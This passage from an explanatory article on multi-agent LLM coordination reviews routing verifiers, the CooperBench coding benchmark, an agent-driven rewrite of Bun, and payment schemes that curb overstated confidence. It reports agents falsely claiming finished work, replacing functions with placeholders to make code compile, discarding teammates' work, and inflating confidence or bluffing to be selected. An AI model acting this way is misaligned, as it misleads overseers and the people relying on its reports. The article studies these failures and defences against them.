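The single agent needed careful design to do this well. In an earlier version, it rewrote all nine routes in every answer and produced a safe plan in one run out of ten. Letting it change one route at a time raised that to nine out of ten, and presenting the map and the robots' positions more clearly raised it to 20 out of 20 on the first map. Comparing a team with the earliest version would have greatly exaggerated the team's benefit.

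When the task covered two floors, the team came within 9 of the optimum on both in 19 of 20 runs, compared with nine runs for the single agent and 16 for the six parallel agents. Its median search took 595 seconds, about half the single agent's 1,200. The team cost $0.45 a run, less than the $0.68 for six parallel agents. But robots on different floors never meet, and the team's results combine its recorded runs on the two maps. The larger task therefore shows what happens when one agent has twice as much to keep track of, and provides little evidence about stronger coupling.

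### Plans that froze with their collisions

For the team without corrections, the coordinator sent agents no information about other agents' robots. The verifier still calculated the full loss and rejected any proposal that raised it. All ten runs on the first map delivered every robot, but each final plan contained one to five collisions, always between robots of different agents. Apart from those collisions, the plans were very good, with an average gap of 3.1.

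The verifier accepted proposals with collisions because delivering the robots lowered the loss by more than the collisions raised it. A robot that waits at its start adds 148 more to the loss than one that takes a shortest route to its goal. An agent that delivers all three of its robots this way lowers the loss by 444, which is more than four collisions add.

After that, many plans stopped changing. In six of the ten runs on the first map and seven of the ten on the second, every agent's robots took shortest routes and avoided each other. Each block was then optimal for its own agent, so the program would not have prompted the model again, and every later round would have repeated the plan. This is a bad Nash equilibrium like the one in the opening section, where A and B both settled at 2.

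Rejecting proposals didn't help either. In another run on the second map, one agent spent the last five rounds proposing routes that were perfect for its own robots but collided with another agent's, and the verifier rejected them every time.

In one run with corrections on the first map, robots 1 and 8, which belonged to different agents, swapped cells at tick 11. The verifier had already reported this pair, so in round 4 the agent that owned robot 1 could see robot 8's route. It moved robot 1 to another shortest route that also arrived at tick 20. This left the agent's local objective unchanged but reduced the correction by 100 and the global loss from 244 to 144, the lowest possible. Without the correction, the two routes would have looked equally good to that agent.

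### Why merging needs a check

Accepting only one proposal per round wastes work. On the first map, in 79 of the 121 rounds that made progress, at least one discarded proposal would also have lowered the loss.

Ilin and Richtárik tried the obvious remedy, which is to accept every proposal in each round. The plan got worse in 32 of 185 rounds on the first map and 37 of 148 on the second. Each agent had planned around the others' old routes, so when several routes changed at once, robots avoided places that were now empty and collided elsewhere. After the first round, plans on the first map averaged 6.3 collisions. The final plans were about as good as with one accepted proposal per round, because each run returned the best plan found along the way, but the search was no faster and needed more answers from the agents.

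A full merge can improve the plan and still be worse than a partial merge, so checking only whether it improves the plan isn't enough. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (Li, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) shows this with a software example. A shop's program must apply a discount once, in either the pricing module or the checkout module. A missing or doubled discount adds 2 points to the loss, and a separate fault in the receipt adds 1. The program starts with no discount and a faulty receipt, so its loss is 3. Three agents propose edits to pricing, checkout and the receipt, which would reduce the loss by 2, 2 and 1 if each were applied alone. Applying all three doubles the discount and leaves a loss of 2, which is better than 3, but applying only the pricing and receipt edits reduces the loss to 0.

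The coordinator in the routing study therefore also tried checking every combination of proposals, only seven with three agents, and accepting the one with the lowest loss. It accepted 1.7 proposals on average in each round that made progress. Compared with accepting one proposal per round, this cut the average search time by about 30 percent, and the team reached its first safe plan 40 to 50 percent sooner. Conflicting proposals were often worth accepting together in the first round, when delivering robots reduced the loss more than the new collisions increased it, and later rounds removed those collisions.

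The faster team stopped short of the target more often on the second map, in six runs instead of one, though this may be chance. The merge rule discarded no improvements in these runs. In the last rounds, the agents either found no improvement or proposed routes that hit robots they hadn't yet been told about.

With 20 agents, there would be more than a million combinations of proposals. But each collision involves only two robots, so the loss of any combination can be calculated from at most 210 checks of single proposals and pairs.

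Li and colleagues also ask how much of the total gain a coordinator can guarantee to keep. Suppose five modules form a ring and each interacts with its two neighbours. Dividing them into groups that contain no neighbours takes three groups, which guarantees only that the best group holds at least a third of the total gain. Considering every pair of modules that aren't neighbours gives a better guarantee. There are five such pairs and each module belongs to two of them, so the pairs' gains add up to twice the total, and the best pair must hold at least two fifths of it. They prove that no coordinator that only selects among the submitted proposals can guarantee more.

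They also tested merging on small code-repair tasks with three modules. In 11 of 28 runs, two agents' first edits worked separately but failed together. Accepting every edit solved none of those 11, accepting the full merge only when it improved the program solved one, and selecting compatible edits solved all 11. On one task under unchecked merging, two agents kept adding the same operation at the same time and then both removing it, leaving five failed checks every round. However, a single agent also solved all 28 runs, and with the smaller of the two models tested, it did so for about a quarter of the team's input cost.

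### When only a joint change helps

Suppose a program has a loss of 1. Changing either of two modules alone raises the loss to 2, but changing both lowers it to 0. This could happen when the modules share an interface that has to be changed in both at once. Ilin and Richtárik call such a state a single-block trap, and the spar in the opening section was stuck in one.

Even perfect corrections leave the agents stuck in such a trap, as difference rewards do. Checking combinations doesn't help either, because the agents return their current blocks and there is nothing to combine. In the theorem, μ would have to be zero, because the agents' separate gains sum to zero while the gap is still 1.

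With one proposal accepted per round, six of the 40 team runs ended in a trap. All six plans were within 3 of the optimum and had already met the stopping target, so the traps did little harm. Other tasks may have deeper traps. Ilin and Richtárik suggest two remedies, which they haven't tested. Each agent could submit several candidates, including some that don't help on their own, so that the coordinator can look for pairs that work together. Alternatively, after a round without progress, one agent could take over two blocks and control six robots. Unchecked merging can pass through a worse plan on the way to a better one, but it also ended in a trap once on each map.

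### Honest agents and an exact verifier

The protocol solves miscoordination among honest agents. Its agents could not game the result because they submitted complete routes, and a program calculated every score by simulating those routes. No agent reported a cost, need or estimate that the coordinator had to take on trust. The agents also had no reason to game the result, since none was rewarded for having its own robots arrive before another agent's.

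The agents' interests hardly conflicted. On both maps, the lowest possible loss equals the sum of the robots' shortest distances, so in the best plan every robot takes a shortest route and every agent gets the best result its local objective allows. The hard part is finding shortest routes that are compatible with each other. In the wing example, by contrast, either aerodynamics or structures has to accept a thickness that is worse for its objective.

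The guarantees also cover only the loss as written. If real robots needed an empty cell between them and the loss left this out, the team would produce unsafe routes and the theorem would still hold. A later section covers AI agents that pass imperfect tests without doing the task. The coordinator also needs to know which blocks interact. Li and colleagues warn that if its list of dependencies omits a real one, it may treat conflicting edits as compatible. The routing team avoided this risk by assuming any two agents on a floor could interfere.

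### If another agent supplied the correction

Now suppose B's agent wants its robot to arrive early and also supplies the correction for A's agent. Robots A and B are about to collide, and the loss is 104. B's agent claims that its robot will occupy the crossing from tick 1 to tick 5, although it needs only tick 1. A's agent therefore proposes waiting five ticks. A arrives at tick 7 and B at tick 2, for a loss of 9.

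The exact verifier correctly accepts this improvement, but the best plan has a loss of 5. A could save four ticks by waiting only one tick, but the false correction adds 100 to that option, so A's agent never proposes it. B's agent has ensured that its own robot crosses first and has kept four spare ticks in case it changes its route later, much like the aerospace engineers who held something in reserve.

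An exact verifier therefore limits the damage, because it never lets the loss rise, but it can't choose a plan that no agent submits. In the theorem, the lie is a correction error of 100 at A's best candidate, and searching longer doesn't remove the error.

In a separate experiment, Ilin and Richtárik found this effect with random errors instead of strategic ones. Six simple search programs, without language models, set 48 yes-or-no variables, starting from a gap of 58.6. The researchers added a fixed error to, or subtracted it from, every coefficient in the corrected objectives. Errors of 0.5 changed no decisions, and every run reached the optimum. Errors of 1 left an average gap of 3.1, and errors of 2 left a gap of 30. With errors of 2, searching four times as long in each round only reduced the gap to 29.8. A self-interested agent could probably do more harm with smaller errors by placing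 them where they change a decision.

A coordinator with an exact verifier can catch this kind of lie by putting A's one-tick wait into the plan and seeing that no collision occurs. When the hidden part of the loss is a fixed penalty on each yes-or-no choice, one extra evaluation per choice gives the whole correction, so 48 evaluations would be enough in the experiment above. Better still, the coordinator can build the correction from the verifier's findings, as the routing protocol does, so that B's agent has nothing to misreport.

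This defence fails when the verifier relies on what the agents report. Suppose only B's agent knows how urgent its delivery is, and it claims that each tick adds 10 to its loss instead of 1. If B waits, the total reported loss is 2 + 30 = 32. If A waits, it is 3 + 20 = 23. The verifier will always make A wait, and simulating the routes cannot show that the 10 is false. *OptiLoop* (2026) deals with parties that keep their objectives private and coordinate through price-like signals, but it assumes that the other party's software can be trusted.

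## Coding agents building features in one codebase

The routing agents in the last section didn't have to trust each other, because a program put every proposed route into the shared plan and counted the collisions. Two programmers working on separate copies of the same code have no such check until they combine their work. Until then, each has to rely on what the other says to plan around changes they can't see. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language-model agents do this.

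### Two copies and one merge

The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each must add one feature. In one task, both features add an option to the same function, which sorts items into groups. One option controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group, and the other reverses the order of the groups.

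The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. For every set of features, the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests, so compatible work is always possible. But in 77 percent of tasks, the reference solutions for the individual features conflict with each other.

Each agent works in its own container for up to 100 actions and sees only its own feature's description. The agents can message each other in plain language at any time, and each message arrives at the recipient's next step. At the end, a program merges the two sets of changes, and a small language model helps by resolving trivial conflicts such as formatting differences. If a conflict remains, both agents fail. Otherwise, the program runs both features' tests, which the agents have never seen, on the merged code. The agents succeed only if all the tests pass, so each has a partial objective but they share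 a score.

Pairs of GPT-5 agents completed 183 tasks, or 28 percent, while a single GPT-5 agent given both features completed 315, or 48 percent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs completed 168 and the single agent 307. Khatua and colleagues summarize the success rate for pairs as about 25 percent, roughly half the single agent's rate. On 46 tasks, success fell from 69 percent with two agents to 47 percent with three and 30 percent with four.

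Messages prevented some merge conflicts but barely affected success, although agents used up to a fifth of their actions on them. With a standard merge alone, messaging raised the GPT-5 pairs' merge success from 14 to 20 percent. When the program also repaired conflicts automatically, merge success was 28 percent with or without messages.

In the grouping task, the agents exchanged ten messages, totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. They agreed on this but never confirmed what the code should do. The option for capital letters should have defaulted to "False". The second agent added both options to its copy to avoid a conflict, then reported the default as "True", and neither agent noticed the error.

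### Three kinds of failure

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause.

Expectation failures made up 42 percent. In these, an agent has heard its partner's plan but works as if the partner weren't carrying it out. In one run, agent A was adding a format for a kind of identifier and warned agent B not to add it too. B added its own version anyway. The merge kept B's version, which was wrong, and the tests failed.

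Commitment failures (32 percent) are broken promises. One agent promised to add two settings, `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, to the code that creates an object. It later reported that both were on line 26. The merged code had only the first, and the tests crashed when they tried to use the second.

The remaining 26 percent were communication failures. One agent asked its partner, "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer, so both carried on with assumptions that might not match.

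### Is a broken promise gaming?

The aerospace engineers who padded their estimates stood to gain from it. In CooperBench, an agent gains nothing by falsely reporting that it added a setting, because the missing code makes both agents fail. The agent that reported the wrong default in the grouping task gained nothing either. Poor tracking of promises therefore seems the more likely explanation for most of these cases. Another possible explanation is that a model learned in training that confident reports of finished work earn approval, and keeps making them where they bring no benefit.

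The code may have been written and then lost. In another run, one agent's rewrite of a class erased its partner's additions, although the merge produced no conflict. The first thing to check is therefore the agent's own copy of the code from when it sent the message. If the setting was there, the merge or a later edit removed it; otherwise the message was false, and the next step is to find out why.

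Several experiments could help to answer that:

- Score each agent only on its own feature. If agents then break more of the promises that only help their partners, they are responding to the incentive. Poor tracking should cause about as many broken promises under either score.
- Remind each agent of its promises before it finishes. This should help an agent that has lost track, but not one that gains by breaking its word.
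- Have a neutral questioner ask the agent what it has done. An agent that answers accurately, but tells its partner something else, hasn't lost track.

CooperBench's runs can't settle the question because the agents in every pair shared a score. Part of the remedy is the same either way. Khatua and colleagues suggest making promises checkable, for instance by pasting the new function's exact signature (its name and inputs) into the message and by testing the combined code before calling it safe. A pasted signature would probably have exposed the wrong default. But an agent with something to gain could paste a false signature, so only testing the combined code would be enough in that case.

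### What successful pairs did

Some successful pairs divided the roles and both agents confirmed the split, so neither relied on an announcement the other might have missed. Others divided the code, down to line numbers. A third group negotiated by having one agent propose two complete plans, each stating what both agents would do, and letting the other choose one.

Khatua and colleagues describe these behaviours as rare and unprompted. It is doubtful that the division of code was unprompted, because the agents' instructions told them to split files into non-overlapping line ranges. Planning early seems to help. When the first message contained a plan, 29 percent of runs had merge conflicts, compared with 51 percent otherwise. This is only a correlation, but it held in seven of eight groups of tasks sorted by difficulty.

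### Later models, with and without a lead

The CooperBench project has since tested GPT-5.5. Its *Team harness ablation report* covers 50 tasks, and a larger comparison (CooperBench, 2026) covers nearly all 652. In the lead-and-member team, one agent adds its own feature and then integrates its partner's. The two share a task list and a scratchpad, through which they pass code.

| Arrangement | 50 tasks | Full benchmark |
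|---|---|---|
| Two peers, messages only | 26% | Not included |
| One agent | 48% | 56% |
| Two peers sharing code through Git | 56% | 51% |
| Lead and member | 62% | 61% |

In the first row, which is closest to the January test, pairs still succeeded only about half as often as the single agent. Using a newer model did not close the gap, but organizing the agents better did. Git, a standard tool for sharing and merging code, let peers see each other's actual changes. Peers using Git beat the single agent in the 50-task comparison but not on the full benchmark, so the smaller comparison is too noisy to rank the two.

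The lead's advantage depended on the shared tools. The team's score on the 50 tasks fell from 31 to 15 without the scratchpad and to 20 without the task list, both below the single agent's 24. The team was also slower, with a median run of 4 minutes 23 seconds compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for the single agent, because the lead typically worked for another two minutes after the member had finished.

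CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) made the agents take turns, with the second building on the first's finished code. The second agent often broke the first's feature, so the researchers had each agent write a small test that later agents had to keep passing. On 14 tasks where such breakage was common, this raised the number solved from five to eight, while designs in which the agents worked at the same time solved only two or three. On each of two other sets of tasks, adding the tests lowered the number solved by one. Across all three sets, the total rose only from 19 to 20 out of 38, so the tests seem worthwhile mainly where such breakage is common.

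*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a team of agents turn lessons from its own failures into rules, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface. The software that runs the team then enforces these rules. In one experiment, new agents with no memory of earlier work scored 25.4 percent for correct behaviour without the rules, 34.6 percent with the rules as text, and 41.2 percent when the software also enforced them. The gain from enforcement suggests that agents don't always follow rules they have read. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes similar enforcement of agents' declarations about which code they will change, but its larger trial on CooperBench tasks was only planned.

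Relic's two-agent version passed 79.1 percent of CooperBench tasks after Du and colleagues excluded 183 that they considered broken. Because of that exclusion, the figure isn't directly comparable with the others. If none of the excluded tasks could be passed, removing them would also raise GPT-5's January scores, to 39 percent for pairs and 67 percent for the single agent, without changing the ratio between them. On 47 tasks where every arrangement used the same model, Relic passed 28, the single agent passed 26, and ordinary peers passed fewer than the single agent. Relic therefore made up for what peers usually lose by working together, but showed no clear advantage over a single agent.

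### Assigned work and self-organized work

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compared teams whose tasks were assigned in advance with teams that chose their own. Teams of up to five identical agents worked on coding projects with 20 subtasks each. The researchers varied how many subtasks had to wait for others, since waiting limits how much faster any team can be than a single agent. Five agents can be at most about 3.6 times as fast as one if 90 percent of the work can proceed in parallel, and at most about 1.2 times as fast if only 20 percent can.

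The median speed was 1.36 times that of a single agent for teams with assigned tasks and 0.88 times for self-organizing teams. Agents in self-organizing teams edited the same file at once and silently overwrote each other's changes, replaced teammates' finished files, and started subtasks before the work they depended on existed. These teams had a median of 19 test failures, compared with four for teams with assigned tasks. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything.

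The one disadvantage of assignment was that nobody else picked up the work of a slow agent, known in computing as a straggler. The slowest agent typically lagged the average by 2.6 seconds in assigned teams and 1.4 seconds in self-organizing ones. That delay was small here, but it could matter more when one subtask takes hours. The assigned teams also had an unusually good coordinator, since the researchers knew every dependency in advance. In CooperBench, nobody knows exactly which lines a feature will change until an agent has written it.

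### Reviewers who demand a redesign

A central agent's design needs criticism. *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and K, 2026) compared 12 team structures on eight software-design tasks, from a link shortener to a billing system. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the designs, and three AI models graded them from 1 to 5.

| Structure | Average grade | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
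| One designer, with a reviewer who demands rewrites | 4.64 | $0.43 |
| One designer, with a reviewer from another model family | 4.61 | $0.27 |
| One designer, single attempt | 4.51 | $0.08 |
| One designer, with a reviewer who accepts or rejects | 4.43 | $0.20 |
| Three separate designs, merged (three methods) | 3.66 to 4.33 | $0.33 to $0.34 |

Adversarial review helped only when the reviewer told the designer to discard weak sections and rewrite them from scratch. When the reviewer simply rejected the document, the designer patched it, and the result scored lower than a single attempt. Merging did worst because the merging agent condensed three full designs into a text shorter than any one of them. This is weak evidence about merging in CooperBench, because combining rival versions of a whole design differs from combining two features.

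The winner's lead is fragile. Kanamarlapudi and K write that all three graders ranked it first, but their scores show that only Claude Opus 4.6 did, while the other two scored the reviewer from another model family higher. Weighting the graders equally shrinks the gap between the top two from 0.03 to less than 0.02. No person graded the designs, and nobody built them. A reviewer that keeps asking for more justification may also lead to documents that AI graders rate highly, whether or not the software would be better.

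### Sixty-four agents rewriting Bun

Much larger teams of agents rewrote a major program in 2026, which is surprising if two agents struggle to add 52 lines each. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The agents translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with up to 64 working at once.

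These agents hardly negotiated. Before the translation began, Sumner and Claude wrote a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and agents compiled a table of how long each piece of data must stay in memory. They tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two reviewers looked for faults and another agent applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Sumner's reason for this arrangement is that a writer, human or AI, wants its work accepted.

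The same model failed quickly when the rules were incomplete. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a copy of the code began using Git commands that hid or discarded each other's unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four copies. Later, when told to make everything compile, agents replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. Sumner told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the agents stopped adding placeholders within hours. In both cases, a person who could see the whole project corrected the process instead of leaving the agents to resolve the problem themselves.

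The new version passed 99.8 percent of Bun's existing tests, according to *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (Vaughan, 2026), but it contained 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, where Rust relaxes some of its memory protections. The main reason for the move to Rust was to catch memory errors, so the code could pass the tests with much of that goal unmet. Sumner had planned to translate the code closely first, then gradually reduce the unsafe code. In July, Willison (2026) found the Rust version inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

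Bun's success doesn't show that agents have learned to coordinate as CooperBench requires. The old program already defined what every part should do and how the parts fit together, and the agents could run its tests as often as they liked. CooperBench's agents had to work out how their features fit together without seeing the tests or each other's code. Bun's agents also used a newer model, so the way they were organized can't explain all of their success.

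Agents can build large programs without an existing program to copy. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes how the company's Codex agents produced a new codebase of about a million lines in five months. Three engineers directed the work and merged an average of 3.5 sets of changes each per day.

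## Agents that overstate their confidence to be selected

The agents in CooperBench shared a score, so neither gained from a false report. But if a coordinator can use only some of the agents' work, it may ask each agent how confident it is and choose the work of the most confident. The competing agents then have a reason to exaggerate, as the aerospace engineers had when they padded their estimates.

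### Six agents and two places

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models exaggerate their confidence when they compete to be selected. For each of 200 web-search questions, six agents found documents and reported the probability that those documents were relevant. The coordinator forwarded only the documents from the two agents that reported the highest probabilities. Two agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and four on small Qwen3 models.

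To separate exaggeration from an honest change of mind, the researchers held each agent's documents, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asked the same model for its confidence again. In a neutral condition, nothing depended on the answer. When agents benefited from being selected, they reported confidence 0.218 higher on average than in the neutral condition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection, 95.8 percent reported a figure above the cutoff, compared with none in the neutral condition.

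Exaggeration on this scale makes the reports almost useless for choosing among agents. Zhou and colleagues replayed the questions with a program that always submitted the report with the highest reward. On a scale where 1 is a perfect list of five documents, search quality was 0.274, compared with 0.453 when the coordinator used the agents' real beliefs. In a second test, six specialists diagnosed database faults and the coordinator forwarded the diagnoses from two of them. The success rate was 50 percent with exaggerated reports and 91 percent with honest ones.

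### Why rewarding accuracy isn't enough

A natural remedy is to reward agents for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, which gives an agent its best expected score when it reports the probability it believes. Zhou and colleagues used the Brier score, 1 − (r − y)², where r is the report and y is 1 if the material is relevant and 0 if not. Suppose an agent believes the material has a 0.50 probability of being relevant. Reporting 0.50 scores 0.75 either way. Reporting 0.70 scores 0.91 if the material is relevant and 0.51 if it isn't, which averages 0.71. Exaggerating by 0.20 therefore lowers the expected score by 0.04, and for any belief the expected loss is the square of the exaggeration.

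Now suppose the cutoff is 0.70 and selection is worth 0.1. By reporting just over 0.70, the agent loses 0.04 on the score and gains 0.1. In general, if the score has weight η and selection brings a benefit b, an exaggeration of d that gets the agent selected pays whenever

b > ηd².

Tripling the weight would deter this agent, because it would lose 0.12 by lying. But an agent that believes 0.65 needs to add only 0.05, and would lose less than 0.01 even at triple the weight. Because an agent gets the full benefit as soon as its report reaches the cutoff, one that is close enough to the cutoff still gains by lying, however large the weight.

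When Zhou and colleagues added the accuracy score to the payoff from selection, the average rise in confidence fell from 0.218 to 0.070, but 51.6 percent of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. This result probably overstates how well the score works. Selection was worth 1 and the score had a weight of 1, so even the largest possible lie lost less from the score than it gained from selection. The agents that stayed below the cutoff would have received a higher payoff by crossing it. In a later test, models shown the competing reports and a calculation of each report's payoff crossed the cutoff 75.3 percent of the time.

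Fear of losing trust doesn't solve the problem either. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-round model. If the user expected honesty, she would put a failure down to bad luck, so the agent could safely bluff. A language model given this role claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail. It had been told its true chance of success, so poor self-knowledge can't explain the overstatement. They calculate that such reporting destroys 68 percent of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss remains even if the user knows how the agent bluffs, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

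### Payments that make honesty pay

Zhou and colleagues build their mechanism from several payments, starting with one that cancels the benefit of selection. If selection is worth 0.1, the coordinator deducts 0.1 from every agent it selects. The agent that believes 0.50 then loses 0.04 by claiming 0.70 and gains nothing from being selected. This deduction and the accuracy score are enough on their own to make honesty the best choice. Zhou and colleagues call this simpler rule compensated proper scoring and credit it to Craig Boutilier's 2011 work.

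Scoring every agent means checking all the work, which can take a lot of resources. The coordinator can instead audit agents at random and scale up their payments. With a 30 percent audit rate, it divides each audited agent's score by 0.3 and gives the others no score, so the average payment stays the same. The random choice must not depend on the agents' reports, and it must include agents that the coordinator didn't select. If only selected agents could earn a score, the agent that believes 0.50 would get nothing by being honest and 0.71 on average by claiming 0.70, so it would again gain by overstating its confidence.

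Rare audits make the payments erratic. At a 10 percent audit rate, the variance of the payments was about 15 times as high as with full auditing in the search task and 30 times as high in the database task. The coordinator audited no agents in more than half of the rounds.

The full mechanism also charges each agent for the loss it causes the others. This charge, called the Clarke pivot, comes from work by the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves in the early 1970s. Suppose there are two equal places, B reports 0.90, C reports 0.70, and A believes 0.50. If A exaggerates and takes C's place, the others lose C's reported value of 0.70, so A pays 0.70. The coordinator credits A with 1 if its work proves useful, which A expects half the time. A therefore expects to lose, on average, 0.20 from the charge and credit combined and another 0.04 on its score. Under the simpler rule, it would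 lose only the 0.04.

An agent that should be selected still profits from reporting its confidence honestly. If A's true confidence were 0.80, it would expect a credit of 0.80 and pay 0.70, for an expected profit of 0.10.

The accuracy score is still necessary. Without it, if A believes 0.50, it could report anything below 0.70 and get the same result, because it would not be selected and would pay nothing. With the score, A's single best report is its true belief, whatever the other agents report.

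The Clarke charge also solves the thickness dispute from the section on prices. A's ideal is 1, B's is 3, each agent's loss is the squared distance from its ideal, and the coordinator chooses the average of the reported ideals. If both are honest, the thickness is 2. Without B it would have been 1, so B raises A's loss from 0 to 1 and pays 1. Adding B's own loss of 1 brings its total to 2. If B claims its ideal is 5, it gets a thickness of 3 and has no loss, but it pays 4. If it understates its ideal as 5/3, which helped when it had to buy thickness at the going price, its total is about 2.9. B's total is always its own loss plus A's, and the coordinator minimizes that sum when B tells the truth.

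A also pays 1, so the coordinator collects 2. It can't simply hand the money back, because a refund that depends on an agent's own report would give that agent a new reason to lie.

The coordinator must also find the best option. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) points out that Clarke and Groves payments don't guarantee honesty otherwise. Picking the two highest reports only takes sorting, but finding the best coupled wing is much harder, and an optimizer that stops at a local optimum would lose the guarantee.

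### When the simpler rule wins

Zhou and colleagues tested both rules on language models, but only when the models had a calculator that listed the expected payoff of every allowed report. The models still chose which report to submit. The table covers the 200 search questions.

| Result | Accuracy score alone | Compensated score | Full mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between report and belief | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
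| Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Questions with the same selection and order as honest reports | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Reports that had the highest expected payoff | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |
| Average squared error against outcomes | 0.729 | 0.412 | 0.403 |

The simpler rule kept reports closer to the agents' beliefs and reproduced the honest selection more often. The full mechanism had fewer crossings and a slightly lower squared error. The agents' actual beliefs had an error of 0.414, so the full mechanism's lower error came from reports that departed from those beliefs and happened to be closer to the outcomes, not from greater honesty.

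The full mechanism does better when agents misjudge their payoffs, because a lie that changes the selection lowers the agent's payoff by more. In a replay where programs chose reports using payoff estimates with small random errors added by the researchers, 18.6 percent of reports changed the selection under the compensated score and 11.2 percent under the full mechanism. Giving the accuracy score eight times the weight roughly closed this gap but also made the score payments eight times as large. With the mistakes the models actually made using the calculator, the simpler compensated score did better on most measures, so it seems the better starting point when the coordinator knows exactly what selection is worth.

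Neither rule makes beliefs accurate. These agents' honest beliefs had a squared error of 0.414, whereas always answering 0.50 would give an error of only 0.25. When the agents first revised their beliefs together, the error fell to 0.198, but search quality also fell, from 0.453 to 0.364. Even well-calibrated reports may not help the coordinator choose between agents. If half of all contributions are useful and every agent reports 0.50, the reports are well calibrated but identical.

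### Whether language models follow the incentives

A rule that makes honesty the best choice only helps if agents recognize that honesty is best. The simplest test is a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is the Clarke charge for a single item. An agent's bid determines whether it wins but not how much it pays, so bidding its true value is always safe.

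In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran such an auction among agents that valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. With Llama 4 Scout, the agent that valued it at 90 bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it did so in only one, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. That agent won every trial with both models, so the outcomes alone would not have shown the difference. The inexact bids did no harm because any bid above 65 won at the same price. But if a rival had valued the item at 80, a bid of 75 would have lost.

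Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found larger errors in four older models, including GPT-4o. For items worth up to $49, bids differed from the true value by $3.20 on average. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit, which makes sense only where winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o bid 82 to 88 percent of its value under three different payment rules, so it was mostly following a habit. Briefly explaining that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what it pays, cut the average error to $1.95. According to Zhu and colleagues, more capable models already bid close to their true values, so the results for older models may be a poor guide to current ones.

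Better evidence that newer models respond to the rules comes from *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026), which had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rank employers or schools in markets without money. Under deferred acceptance, an applicant who loses a place can try the next choice without disadvantage, so an honest ranking is safe. The models ranked honestly 95 percent of the time in settings where about 55 percent of people had done so. Under the Boston mechanism, places fill permanently in each round, so an applicant who aims too high at first can lose a good second choice. The models often misreported their preferences under this mechanism, and many got better matches by doing so.

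The models weren't always as honest as the theory predicts. Under top trading cycles, where an honest ranking is also safe, Gemini's honesty rate was mostly between 70 and 90 percent. Describing the market as one for jobs instead of schools lowered honesty from 62 to 58 percent across all the mechanisms. The models also sometimes named the mechanism or its best strategy in their explanations, though neither was named in the prompts. Some of their honesty may come from training data about these famous mechanisms, which wouldn't help with a new one such as Zhou and colleagues' audited payments.

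### When the prompt changes the preference

Clarke and Groves payments assume that each agent has a true value to report. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that this assumption fails for language models, because the same model can rank the same options differently under different prompts. Guo's proof that honest reporting is then not always best reverses the sign of the Clarke payment. With the correct sign, honesty remains the best choice under any fixed prompt.

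The argument is still based on a real weakness. A structures agent could honestly report two different values for the same wing if one prompt prioritized weight and another prioritized safety, and no payment could settle which value the design needs. Whoever writes the prompt can also shift the result without the agent misreporting. In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, telling older models to be risk-averse raised the average error from $3.20 to $4.71, although bidding the true value was still the best strategy.

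Guo recommends rules that make honesty obviously safe: at every step, the worst result of an honest choice is at least as good as the best result of a dishonest one. An auction with a rising price has this property, because a bidder only has to stay in until the price reaches what the item is worth to it. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, this format cut the average underbid from $2.67 to about $0.50.

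Another approach is to have software enforce truthful bids instead of letting agents choose them, as *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) does in its second-price auctions. This stops an agent from shading its bid, but the software still needs an estimate of the agent's value, and an agent that could influence that estimate could exaggerate its value.

### What the payments assume

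The coordinator has to know what selection is worth to each agent. When Zhou and colleagues made this figure wrong by 5 percent, the share of questions where the selection matched the honest one fell from 100 percent to 46.5 percent under the full mechanism and to about 15 percent under the compensated score. Near the cutoff, even a small hidden benefit is enough to make overstating confidence worthwhile. Suppose A believes 0.69, its rival reports 0.70, and selection brings A a hidden benefit of 0.02. Under the full mechanism, A loses about 0.01 by claiming 0.71, so it still gains overall. A hidden benefit could be the extra customers an agent's developer wins when a coordinator often selects that agent.

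Outcomes also have to be auditable, including those of agents the coordinator didn't select. An auditor can read a document that the coordinator didn't use. But if a team rejects a wing design, nobody builds it, so nobody can measure its weight in service to check the forecast.

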